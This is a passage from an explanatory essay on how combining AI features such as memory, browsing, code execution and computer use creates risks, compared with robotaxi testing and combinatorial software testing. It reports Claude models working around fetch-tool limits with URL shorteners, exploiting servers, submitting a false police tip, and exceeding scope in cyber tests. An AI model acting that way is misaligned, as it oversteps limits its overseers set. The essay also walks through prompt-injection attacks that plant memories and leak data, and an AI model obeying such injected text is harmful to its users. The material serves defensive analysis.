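Memory and page fetching together complete the trifecta, and an email tool can do it alone. Some of the ways data can leak are also easy to overlook. *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection of Willison's later posts, includes an attack on the agents in Notion, a workplace app. A day after the agents were released, a researcher showed that a hostile document could make one leak a company's data through its web search tool. A developer might reasonably have thought of search as a way to bring information in. Agents that click and type can also leak data by filling in forms.

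The trifecta describes theft, so it leaves out some of the harm that memory and browsing can do together. A page that plants a false memory can do harm without sending anything out. For example, it could make the assistant recommend a fraudulent investment for months.

### Memories planted in ChatGPT, 2024

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found in 2024 that outsiders could write to ChatGPT's memory. His post *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* describes how they could do this through connected apps, uploaded documents and browsing. Rehberger reported the problem in May, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue.

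OpenAI had known about a separate weakness since April 2023. ChatGPT could show images from other websites, so an injected instruction could make it send data to an attacker in the image request. In December 2023, OpenAI introduced url_safe, a check on whether an address is safe to display, but it protected only the web version. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and in 2024 OpenAI released Android and macOS apps with the same weakness.

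Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* explains how Rehberger combined the two weaknesses in the macOS app in June 2024. When the user asked ChatGPT to read a hostile page, the page planted an instruction in memory. The instruction then entered the context of every new conversation, and the app kept sending out the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies even if the user never opened the page again.

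Each weakness had looked less serious alone. A false memory could mislead the user but could not send data out, and an image leak ended with the conversation. Each also had a safeguard. Users could inspect and delete their memories, but had little reason to if they saw no sign of a leak. The address check would have blocked many image leaks, but not in the macOS app.

In September 2024, OpenAI fixed the macOS app so that it could no longer send data out through images. Embrace The Red noted that web pages could still plant false memories.

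OpenAI also separated browsing from memory. In 2025, ChatGPT read web pages through another model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* reports that text on a web page could still plant memories that made ChatGPT leak other memories. The attacker didn't need to own the site and could put the text in a comment section. OpenAI had not fixed this when Tenable published its advisory. In November, The Hacker News (2025) described what appears to be the same technique. The separation can't be complete, because the main model has to read what SearchGPT reports about the page.

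OpenAI had meanwhile expanded ChatGPT's memory to include past conversations. In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, Rehberger found that ChatGPT placed information from past chats in the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of the context, where an injected instruction could access it. He also found that OpenAI had not closed some gaps in url_safe that he had reported in October 2024. Expanding memory had therefore increased how much data an old weakness in another feature could leak.

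### Memories leaked from Claude, 2026

Anthropic anticipated this kind of leak when it designed Claude's page fetching. Its developer guide warns against using the tool where Claude handles untrusted text alongside sensitive data. As a safeguard, Claude could open only addresses that the user had supplied, that a web search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. This blocked the simplest leak, in which the model follows an injected instruction to put private data into a new address and open it.

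Willison tested the safeguard in the consumer version of Claude in September 2025 and concluded that an attacker couldn't use the tool to get data out. Ten months later, Paul showed that an attacker could, by building a website that gave Claude a plausible reason to identify its user. Claude revealed the user's name, home city and employer to the site, with no visible sign of this in the conversation.

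The safeguard failed because it checked where each address came from, but not whether Claude's choice among the permitted addresses depended on something private. The attacker controlled the links on the site, so those choices could reveal information. Claude's own caution, another safeguard, stopped Paul's cruder attempts but not the more believable story.

Paul wrote that "the memory system itself is secure", which is fair if the attacker has no way to reach it. Page fetching without memory would have exposed much less. The leak needed both features, so a test of either alone could easily have missed it.

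Willison (2026) reports in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Anthropic closed the gap by removing Claude's ability to follow links on pages it had fetched. Anthropic didn't pay Paul a reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. The fix makes browsing less useful even for people who don't use memory. If someone asks Claude to read a long online manual, for instance, it can't follow links from the table of contents and has to search for the other pages or ask for their addresses.

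A narrower fix would have blocked these links only when memory was on. The harness can easily detect that setting, but it can't easily detect whether the conversation itself contains something private, such as a medical question. Anthropic's broader restriction protects those conversations too. California's November 2026 freeway order was broad for a similar reason, since Waymo's cars couldn't reliably recognize closed lanes.

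Rehberger and Paul both demonstrated their attacks but reported no real victims, so their work shows that combining memory with browsing was dangerous, but not how often anyone exploited it. Restrictions on browsing can also fail without an attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude itself sometimes got around limits in its fetch tool.

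### What developers restrict

Developers give memory and browsing separate settings, and ChatGPT users can also open a temporary chat that doesn't use memory. OpenAI has put "Elevated Risk" labels on some features that connect to the network (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). Each label applies to a single feature, so the labels don't help users work out which combinations to avoid.

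OpenAI's main restriction on addresses is a system called Safe Url. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, the system checks whether an independent index of the web already contains it. An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If the address isn't in the index, ChatGPT tries another site or asks the user to approve it. OpenAI decided that a list of trusted sites wasn't enough, because a trusted site can forward a visitor to an untrusted one. Frequent warnings about unlisted sites could also train people to click through them without reading.

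OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says an attacker needs a "source", a way to influence the system, and a "sink", an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Safe Url is meant to intervene only when the two are combined and information from the conversation is about to be sent out. It can't recognize every secret, so it relies on checking whether the address is public.

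Developers have also switched memory off in some products. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, started without memory across sessions, according to Adversa AI's *ChatGPT Agent Security Risks*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes how the agent could still reach private data through connections to services such as Google Drive. Leaving out memory made it harder for an attack to persist, but it didn't remove private data from the trifecta.

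OpenAI added a separate rule for links from emails after an attack called ZombieAgent. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reported that ChatGPT could no longer open these links unless they were in a public index or the user had typed them in.

| Measure | What it limits | Feature or combination |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2024 macOS fix | Showing images from unsafe addresses | Feature |
| Anthropic's 2026 fix | Following links on fetched pages | Feature |
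| SearchGPT | Access to memories while reading pages | Combination |
| ChatGPT agent at launch | Memory during agent tasks | Combination |
| ZombieAgent fix | Opening links that came from emails | Combination |
| Safe Url | Sending conversation data to outside addresses | Combination, using public addresses as a proxy |

Restrictions on combinations of features preserve more of the product than restrictions on individual features, but they require the harness to track where text came from or what a request contains. The ZombieAgent rule, for instance, works only if the system can identify links that came from an email. Restrictions on individual features are simpler to enforce, but they remove some functionality for every user.

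Willison and OpenAI agree that filters can't catch every injection. If a filter stops 95% of attacks, an attacker who tries 20 independent variations has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. OpenAI cites a 2025 attack that used a hostile email to make ChatGPT leak data during web research. In tests, it worked half the time. Willison recommends removing one of the three parts, usually the ability to send data out, while OpenAI usually leaves all three in place and checks the data being sent.

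The two cases support Willison on reliability, since url_safe and Claude's address rule both had gaps that their designers missed or left open. But removing one part of the combination would make the assistant much less useful to the many people who want one that knows their circumstances and can look things up. Checking outgoing data is a reasonable compromise for planning a holiday, but probably not for handling a company's secrets.

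OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a stricter, optional setting for people with sensitive data. The setting limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so that ChatGPT sends no live requests to outside sites, and turns off agent mode and deep research. OpenAI first offered it to organizations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI doesn't promise that the setting will stop every leak, and lists "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" among the remaining risks.

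Lockdown Mode leaves memory on, and the stored pages can still contain injected instructions. These instructions could create a memory that has no effect until the user turns Lockdown Mode off, which takes two clicks for a single chat. Nobody has reported such an attack, but Lockdown Mode doesn't prevent one.

Switching features off after an attack doesn't remove a planted memory. The entry remains if the user turns off browsing, and if a Claude user pauses memory, the entry comes back when they resume. Deleting the conversation in which Claude read the page doesn't delete the entry either, though it would have under the daily summary that Anthropic replaced in August. The user now has to find and delete the planted entry, or reset memory and lose everything else that Claude has saved.

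## Code execution and computer use: features that can replace other features

Code execution and computer use make other features harder to withhold, because an assistant with either one can often do the work of features that its developer has switched off or never released. If a developer removes the email tool but leaves a command shell with network access, the assistant can write a short program that sends email. With a mouse, a keyboard and a signed-in browser, it can send email from the user's webmail.

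The table shows how code execution or computer use can replace some common AI features. Driving conditions don't replace each other this way. A robotaxi allowed to drive at night still can't use the freeway until its operator and the regulator allow it.

| Missing feature | Substitute using code | Substitute using a screen | What blocks the substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page fetching | A program that requests the page | A web browser | No network connection |
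| Memory | A file that a later session reads | A note in an online document | A fresh computer and no lasting accounts |
| Email | A program that contacts the mail service | Webmail | No passwords or signed-in accounts |
| Code execution | — | A terminal window, or a website that runs code | Limits on which programs and sites the assistant can open |

The limits in the last column are settings of the computer and accounts the assistant uses, so a list of the assistant's features doesn't show them.

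Substitutes can also make the interaction between two features negative. Suppose an assistant leaks private data 20 times per million tasks whether it has an email tool, a shell with network access, or both, because an attacker needs only one way to get the data out. With neither, it never leaks. The interaction is 20 − 20 − 20 + 0 = −20.

A negative interaction means that the pair is less risky than its parts added together, but withdrawing only the email tool or only the shell still leaves 20 leaks per million tasks. Negative interaction also makes features look safe when they are added late. A developer who already offers the shell and then adds email will measure no increase in leaks, and may wrongly conclude that email is safe in any product.

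### The settings of the sandbox

In July 2023, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's code interpreter to its paying users. It ran Python programs in a sandbox without internet access, so it could analyze an uploaded spreadsheet but not download a web page.

The cloud version of Codex launched in May 2025 with a similar limit, as the agent had no internet access while it worked. In June, OpenAI let users turn access on and choose which sites the agent could contact and which kinds of request it could make. This was useful because most software depends on packages that the agent may need to download. It also meant that Codex could now reach other people's computers, though it was still a coding agent under the same name.

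| System | Network access for the code it runs |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's code interpreter, 2023 | None |
| Codex in the cloud, May 2025 | None while the agent worked |
| Codex in the cloud, June 2025 | Off by default; users could allow chosen sites |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Limited |
| An outside partner's cybersecurity tests of Claude, disclosed in 2026 | None intended, but open by mistake |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | Open on purpose |

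A list of permitted sites is a less clear boundary than it looks, because every site on it gives an agent additional abilities. A site that hosts software packages may also let its users publish files, so an agent permitted to download from it might also be able to upload to it. Allowing only requests that read data prevents such uploads, but the agent can still send out a secret in the address of a request, as it can with page fetching.

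*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on where agents' boundaries fail. It argues that agents are safer when the system's structure enforces a boundary than when a prompt merely states it. It finds that isolation in code interpreters and coding agents often fails before any code runs, when someone selects, configures or trusts a tool too early. It also cites research showing that an agent's series of calls can be unsafe even when each call looks harmless.

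Two sets of incidents in 2026 show how much a model's access depends on configuration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. All four happened in tests built by the same partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the open internet. Its list of tools would presumably have looked the same with or without that connection.

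Finding where the boundary had failed was also hard. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts with internet access that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found this set in August while gathering material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, filtered them for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

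Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check of recent internal evaluations of models before release. Where Anthropic had used its own sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic also introduced a classifier that detects when models probe the test environment or unexpectedly get online, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

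The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately opened the internet connection, which was its standard practice for cybersecurity tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. The institute had switched off the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models, so the figure doesn't describe what ordinary users would see. Without an internet connection, the same actions would have stayed inside the simulation. The institute no longer turns on internet access by default.

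### Attacks on an agent in the browser

The boundary of Anthropic's computer-use tool is less clear than its list of only 17 actions suggests, because a developer can know every action on the list without knowing what it will do. One of the actions is a click, which can archive a message, accept a contract or transfer money, depending on what is on the screen.

In August 2025, Anthropic began a pilot of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate the user's browser. The company tested it with 123 prompt injection attacks covering 29 scenarios (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Without safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, a malicious email claimed that the user's emails had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking. Safeguards reduced the success rate to 11.2% in autonomous mode, where Claude acts without a person approving each step. Anthropic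 called this a meaningful improvement over its existing computer-use product, which developers were already using.

The reported fall from about 24% to 11% is therefore right, but the test was fairly small. Of the 123 attacks, about 29 worked before the safeguards and about 14 afterward. Many were also variations on a shared scenario, so they provide less information than 123 unrelated attacks would.

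Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to imagine that releasing such an agent without completely reliable protection would be a good idea. Anthropic itself didn't recommend autonomous mode.

The latest comparable figure is far lower. Anthropic reports an attack success rate below 0.08% against Claude Opus 4.8 in internal tests that combine attack techniques known to be effective. The table shows how many attempts an attacker would need for a 50% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent.

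| Configuration | Attack success rate | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025, without safeguards | 23.6% | 3 |
| Pilot, August 2025, with safeguards | 11.2% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below 0.08% | More than 860 |

The improvement is probably real and large, but the 2025 and later figures may come from different tests, so their ratio isn't a reliable measure of it. Developers have also had a chance to defend against known techniques. Establishing a rate this low takes a large test, since Anthropic would need about 3,750 independent attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.08%. At that rate, a hostile page read by a million agents could still succeed up to 800 times.

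Anthropic has meanwhile reduced how much a person has to approve. The side panel of Cowork now defaults to "Automatically approve", which lets Claude carry out actions it judges to be lower-risk and has it stop at those that look unsafe. An automated check can also examine the latest screenshot. This differs from the unscreened autonomy that Anthropic advised against in 2025, but safety now depends more on the model and the check and less on the user.

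The extension also combines computer use with code execution through a tool that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes how outside security researchers took over the user's accounts on several platforms, starting with an instruction hidden in an email. The damage went well beyond the deleted emails in Anthropic's example, though the demonstration doesn't show how often such an attack would work.

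### How weaknesses in browsers combine

In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a study of agentic browsers, which are web browsers with an AI agent built in. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* does not name the products it attacked, because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure. It sorts their weaknesses into four kinds, according to how data moves:

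- untrusted text enters the conversation;
- private data enters the conversation from sites where the user is signed in;
- the agent uses the conversation to change something in the user's browser or accounts;
- data from the conversation goes out to the internet.

The researchers demonstrated attacks that used these weaknesses singly and together.

| Weaknesses the attack used | What the attacker could do |
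|---|---|
| Untrusted text enters | Make the agent give false information |
| Untrusted text enters, data goes out | Steal the conversation |
| Untrusted text enters, private data enters, data goes out | Steal data from the user's accounts on other sites |
| Untrusted text enters, the agent changes something | Sign the user in to the attacker's account, or add illegal sites to the browsing history |

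Attackers could steal data from the user's other accounts because the browsers automatically reused the user's logins when the agent opened a page. A page-fetching tool usually retrieves only what a logged-out visitor could see, but a browser agent can also access the user's private content, such as bank balances and messages. Computer use in a signed-in browser can therefore supply all three parts of the lethal trifecta without any other feature.

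Trail of Bits extracted data even where a browser restricted which sites the agent could contact, and it also used ordinary web searches to send data out. A developer who removed only the tool for opening arbitrary addresses would have left both methods available.

The company mainly recommends extending the same-origin policy, a rule browsers have used for decades to stop code from one site reading another site's data. The browser would keep a list of every site and file that had contributed to the conversation. If the list were empty, the agent could make requests freely. If it contained one site, the agent could contact only that site. If it contained two or more, the agent couldn't make any requests, because nobody could tell which had influenced the model.

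This rule would prevent many of the thefts, but also a lot of ordinary work. An agent planning a trip to Lisbon could read an airline's site and book a flight through it. If it read a second airline's site to compare prices, it couldn't book with either. Trail of Bits treats web search as content from many sites, so the agent couldn't search for airlines and then make a booking in the same conversation.

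The company also suggests running the agent in a separate browser without the user's logins. That keeps private data out but makes these products much less convenient. Another suggestion is to replace broad tools with narrow ones, such as a tool that works only with Gmail. This would turn computer use back into features that a developer could test and withdraw one at a time. But the developer might need dozens of tools. The agent would also lose some of the flexibility that makes computer use both worth offering and hard to stage, because it would be less able to handle sites that had no tool.

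### What tools add to a model's ability

Tools change what a model can accomplish even when no attacker is involved. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported that the model scored 37.5% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, and 45.8% with web search and code execution. On AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition, code execution raised the model's score from 95% to 100%.

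The scores on Humanity's Last Exam don't show how much each tool contributed. Suppose search alone would have raised the score from 37.5% to 42%, and code execution alone to 39%. Adding those gains predicts 43.5% with both tools, 2.3 points below the actual 45.8%, so the tools would have added more together than separately. If the separate scores had been 45% and 40%, the prediction would be 47.5%, and the tools would have partly duplicated each other. Readers could tell these cases apart if Google published all four scores, with no tools, search alone, code execution alone and both.

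The combined effect of the features matters more for a release decision than what each one adds. If a developer tests a model for dangerous knowledge without tools and then releases it with search and a command shell, the test may understate what users can do with it. The test could also overstate this, because an agent with many tools can lose track of its task or choose the wrong tool. The developer therefore needs to test the version it plans to release.

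### Products that arrive as bundles

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025. According to OpenAI, it combined deep research, which carries out long investigations and writes reports; Operator, which works through a remote browser; a terminal for running code, with limited network access; and connections to outside services such as Google Drive.

OpenAI treated the launch as "High capability" in biology and chemistry under its safety framework and activated the stricter safeguards for that level. A system reaches the threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that this system could, and called the decision precautionary. It also added safeguards for new risks, including those from terminal access and the larger number of users.

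The biological safeguards thus applied to the launch as a whole rather than to any one feature. If OpenAI had later removed the terminal, it would have had to test the remaining combination again before returning to the earlier safeguards, because the model, the browser and the research tool together might still have reached the threshold.

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI introduced a much broader bundle of features called Dots. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as always-on agents "built to handle everything". They can schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reported that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

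OpenAI staged some parts of the Dots launch. It offered Dots first to subscribers on its more expensive plans, then opened them to those paying $20 a month on December 2. Less than a day after delaying GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, OpenAI launched Dots on GPT-6 Astra, which it had already released, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). It therefore avoided introducing a new model and a new product at once, but it introduced browsing, email, purchases and a cloud computer for each agent together.

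Much of the published testing covers the model alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 days before the launch of Dots, covers whether the model resists prompt injection, obeys warnings and restrictions, stays honest when a search tool is broken, and communicates with other agents in unintended ways. Two parts come closer to testing a complete product. One looks for misconduct in realistic work environments, and the other simulates OpenAI's internal Codex traffic to forecast how the model will misbehave.

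Dots add protections that the model doesn't have by itself. The headings in OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) include a protected workspace for each agent, secure sign-ins, rules that the user can set, and a separate check before an agent acts. The model's test results leave out some of these protections, so they could overstate the danger of Dots. They could also understate it, because an agent with a user's email, payment details and its own computer has more ways to cause harm than a model in a narrower test.

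Anthropic published an attack success rate for its browser pilot, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one for Dots as a complete product. A single figure would be useful but incomplete, since each user connects different apps. If users could choose any five of 30 apps, there would be 142,506 combinations. OpenAI could still test the most popular combinations and those that mix strangers' messages, private data and payments.

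A test of the whole bundle would show whether it was safe enough to release, but not which part to remove if it failed. To find out, OpenAI would have to repeat the test with parts switched off. This is harder when parts can substitute for each other, because the agent may complete the same harmful action through a part that is still on.

### Switching off the internet

In October 2026, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had found that Claude was taking unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic sorted these actions into four categories:

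- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using services that shorten web addresses to get around limits in its fetch tool.

Two of these are clearly substitutions. Running commands on somebody else's server is a form of code execution Anthropic hadn't given Claude, and the URL shorteners let through requests the fetch tool was supposed to block. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic called most of the behavior "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. An assistant with this tendency will look for substitutes even when no attacker tells it to.

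The incident in the title happened on July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic 81 days later.

Anthropic's instructions had prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported. A list of forbidden actions works poorly for a feature that can operate almost any website, because whoever writes the list has to foresee what every form might do. Anthropic could instead have listed the sites and actions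 that were allowed, but then Claude couldn't have practiced on random pages.

The classifier that Anthropic introduced in August wouldn't necessarily have caught a case like this either. It checks for attempts to escape a test and for *unexpected* internet access, but a task on live web pages requires access, and the harm came from how Claude used it.

Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact, and it is changing Claude's training to make them less likely. It will keep live access off until it has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

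Like California's freeway order, the suspension was broad, because Anthropic couldn't yet rely on its monitoring to detect the harmful actions. It instead withdrew the network connection that all of them needed. Network access is easier to remove than the features that use it, because one setting can cut off browsing, code and computer use together, along with any substitutes the model might find. This only works if the setting actually closes the connection, and the summer's incidents had shown that a connection can stay open when everyone believes it is closed.

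Waymo could keep testing on freeways under supervision, but Anthropic turned off live access for every internal evaluation, including any a person could have supervised. Anthropic can still replay old incidents to see whether its monitoring catches them, and it can build copies of websites. But a monitor that catches every known case may miss a new one, and a copied website won't contain a form its builders overlooked.

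The suspension applied to Anthropic's evaluations, not its products. Customers could still use Claude on live websites while the company could not test it there, which reverses the usual order of staged expansion.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have said what the October suspension cost. The summer incidents were expensive. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company paused some training and moved teams to security work, and that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous job. The October suspension may have cost less than the summer incidents, but while it lasts, Anthropic has to judge how new models will behave on the live web mostly from simulations and older data.

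## How often combinations cause failures, in driving and in AI

The cases so far show that combinations of conditions or features can cause failures, but not how often they do. A developer can reasonably test features one at a time if only one failure in a thousand requires two features at once, but if one in three does, that kind of testing would miss too many failures.

Software engineers have counted failures caused by combinations of factors for decades. Their counts are a starting point for estimating how often such failures occur in robotaxis and AI assistants. They have also found a way to test for these failures without running every combination.

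### Covering every pair or triple

A developer with five features that can each be on or off has 32 possible combinations of settings to test. Each extra feature doubles that number, but the numbers of pairs and triples of features grow much more slowly.

| On/off features | Possible sets | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 45 | 120 |
| 34 | About 17 billion | 561 | 5,984 |

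One test can also cover many pairs at once. The four tests below cover every pair among three features.

| Test | Memory | Browsing | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four settings: both off, both on, and each on without the other. Engineers call this kind of test set a covering array. This one takes four tests instead of the eight needed to try every combination. But it never turns on all three features together, so it would miss a failure that needs three abilities at once, as the lethal trifecta does. To catch such a failure, the developer needs an array that covers every combination of settings for any three features.

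The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of features. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an array of 13 tests that covers every setting of any three out of ten on/off inputs. For 34 on/off switches, 33 tests cover every setting of any three, compared with 17 billion tests for every possible combination. Each test sets all 34 switches, so it covers one setting of each of the 5,984 triples. Covering every setting of any six switches takes 522 tests, according to Seffers in *NIST Releases Better Bug Catcher*. NIST distributes free software that builds these covering arrays.

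Covering arrays can find failures but usually have too few tests to measure the interactions behind them. Estimating the interaction of every pair among ten features involves 56 unknowns: the base rate, ten separate effects and 45 interactions. This requires results from at least 56 different sets of features, so 13 tests are not enough. For five features, the minimum is 16 sets.

### The interaction rule

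In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to be present to trigger a failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the count is two.

A study of 329 error reports from a NASA system that stores and processes scientific data found that one condition was enough to trigger 67% of the failures. The other 33% required a combination of conditions. Two conditions were enough for 26% of all failures, 5% needed three, and 2% needed more.

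Medical devices had even fewer complicated failures. In 109 recalls over 15 years, 97% of the flaws needed at most two conditions to trigger them, and the most complex needed four. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions explained just over 70% of failures, and a few failures needed as many as six.

NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. Most failures need one or two factors, and progressively fewer need three or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, updated in 2024, lists later studies with similar results. NIST has never seen a failure that needed more than six.

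The medical figures may make failures look simpler than they are. The researchers started with 342 recalls, but only 109 had enough information to count the conditions. Complicated failures are probably harder to describe, so the other 233 may include more of them. The browser and server figures may make failures look more complicated than they are, because they include some conditions that might not have been necessary for the failure.

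The way programmers write code probably explains much of the rule. NIST gives the example of a fault that a program reaches only if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. A fault could depend on six such conditions, but programmers seldom nest that many.

A failure that needs only one factor can still be disastrous. Kuhn and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost after a numerical conversion failed in its software. The only operating condition needed to trigger the failure was a higher horizontal velocity than its predecessor, Ariane 4, had reached. In robotaxi terms, the engineers had widened one ODD dimension beyond what the old software could handle.

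### Does the rule apply to AI agents?

NIST's method works best for software with a fixed list of inputs, a known correct answer for each test, and repeatable behavior. AI agents only partly meet these conditions.

AI features have a fixed list of switches, each with two values, but no such list exists for the web pages and emails that an agent reads. Testers can sort these into classes and assume that the agent handles all members of a class alike, as they might assume that a car drives the same in an inch of rain as in 1.1 inches. The assumption is riskier for web pages, because two pages may differ by one sentence, and that sentence may be a prompt injection.

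Engineers testing ordinary software also find it difficult to know the correct answer, which they call the oracle problem. A script can easily check whether an agent deleted a protected file, but it is harder to check whether the agent should have shared a document with a particular colleague, since that can depend on unwritten office rules.

Repeatability matters because NIST's method for tracing a failure compares the combinations in failed tests with those in successful ones. The method rules out any combination that appears in a successful test, which is a mistake if the agent behaves differently each time. If an agent misbehaves in 5% of runs with some set of features, a single run will miss the problem 95% of the time. The developer would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Repeating all 33 tests in the array for 34 switches that many times takes 1,947 runs, which is still manageable.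 If the agent misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, the total rises to about a million.

A bigger difficulty is that agents choose the order of their tool calls. Kuhn and colleagues warned that covering arrays may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. An agent that makes ten calls, each to one of five tools, can follow almost 10 million different sequences with the same features switched on. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) gives examples of how agents can go wrong at different steps, such as silently choosing one of several search matches, acting on outdated information, or failing to check whether an action worked. In a covering array of features, all these sequences would count as one test.

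NIST's data also come mostly from accidents. Attackers look for combinations that work, so the small share of faults that need three or four parts is less reassuring. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, describe an attack with four parts. A poisoned document carries an instruction, unusual characters hide it, the instruction makes the model reveal its prompt, and the model then calls a tool that has too many permissions. They say many real attacks combine techniques like this, but give no rate.

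The interaction rule is therefore a reasonable guide to bugs in the harness, which is ordinary code. It is a much weaker guide to failures in the model, because no programmer wrote a separate branch for "memory on and browsing on".

### When telephone features clashed

Telephone companies had this problem long before AI developers did. By the 1980s, computer-controlled exchanges let them sell features such as call waiting, call forwarding and call screening. Features that worked well alone often interfered with each other when customers used them together, and engineers called this the feature interaction problem.

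In a standard example, Ann's phone has outgoing call screening that blocks calls to Carl's number, and Bob forwards his calls to Carl.

1. Ann dials Bob's number.
2. Ann's exchange finds that Bob isn't on her blocked list and lets the call through.
3. Bob's exchange forwards the call to Carl.
4. Ann is connected to the number that her phone was supposed to block.

Both features worked as their designers intended. Screening creates the block and forwarding gets around it, so all of the harm comes from the interaction. OpenAI faced a similar problem with websites that forward their visitors when it designed Safe Url.

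The phone company could fix this by checking the final destination as well as the number Ann dialed. But that fix can create another interaction, because Ann's exchange would then need the number Bob forwards his calls to, which Bob may want to keep private.

Covering arrays would help here only if the engineers listed the right factors. NIST uses telephone software as an example, with three options each for the type of call, the billing method, the kind of access and the billing server. Nine tests can cover every pair of options, out of 81 possible combinations. None of those tests would find Ann's problem, because the factors don't include the features on the phone she is calling. A test of Ann's account alone would miss it too, however many of her own features it combined.

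### What driving tests have to cover

Robotaxi engineers also have to decide what to list. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, drew up a list from their experience with autonomous vehicle projects. They don't arrive at one number, but their list has 50 headings:

| Part of the list | Headings |
|---|---|
| Operational design domain | 8 |
| Objects | 10 |
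| Events | 7 |
| Maneuvers | 4 |
| Faults and limitations, and responses to them | 21 |

Most headings cover many separate cases. The heading for weather and surroundings includes temperature, wind, visibility, ice, glare and electromagnetic interference. Koopman and Fratrik still expected the list to be incomplete.

The list already included several of the hazards that caused Waymo problems in 2025 and 2026. It classes floods as temporary obstacles, construction zones as departures from the map, and people directing traffic as events. A company could therefore have known about all these hazards in 2019 and still not have tested the combinations that caused trouble.

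Koopman and Fratrik ask engineers to consider combinations of operating conditions, objects and events, maneuvers, and faults. Choosing one heading from each of these four groups gives 8 × 17 × 4 × 21 = 11,424 combinations, before splitting any heading into cases. For each combination, the engineers must either show that the car can handle it or exclude it from its intended use. Koopman and Fratrik warn against dismissing combinations as unlikely, because a large fleet will meet unlikely situations often. They also warn that a combination can be dangerous even after engineers have dealt with each of its parts.

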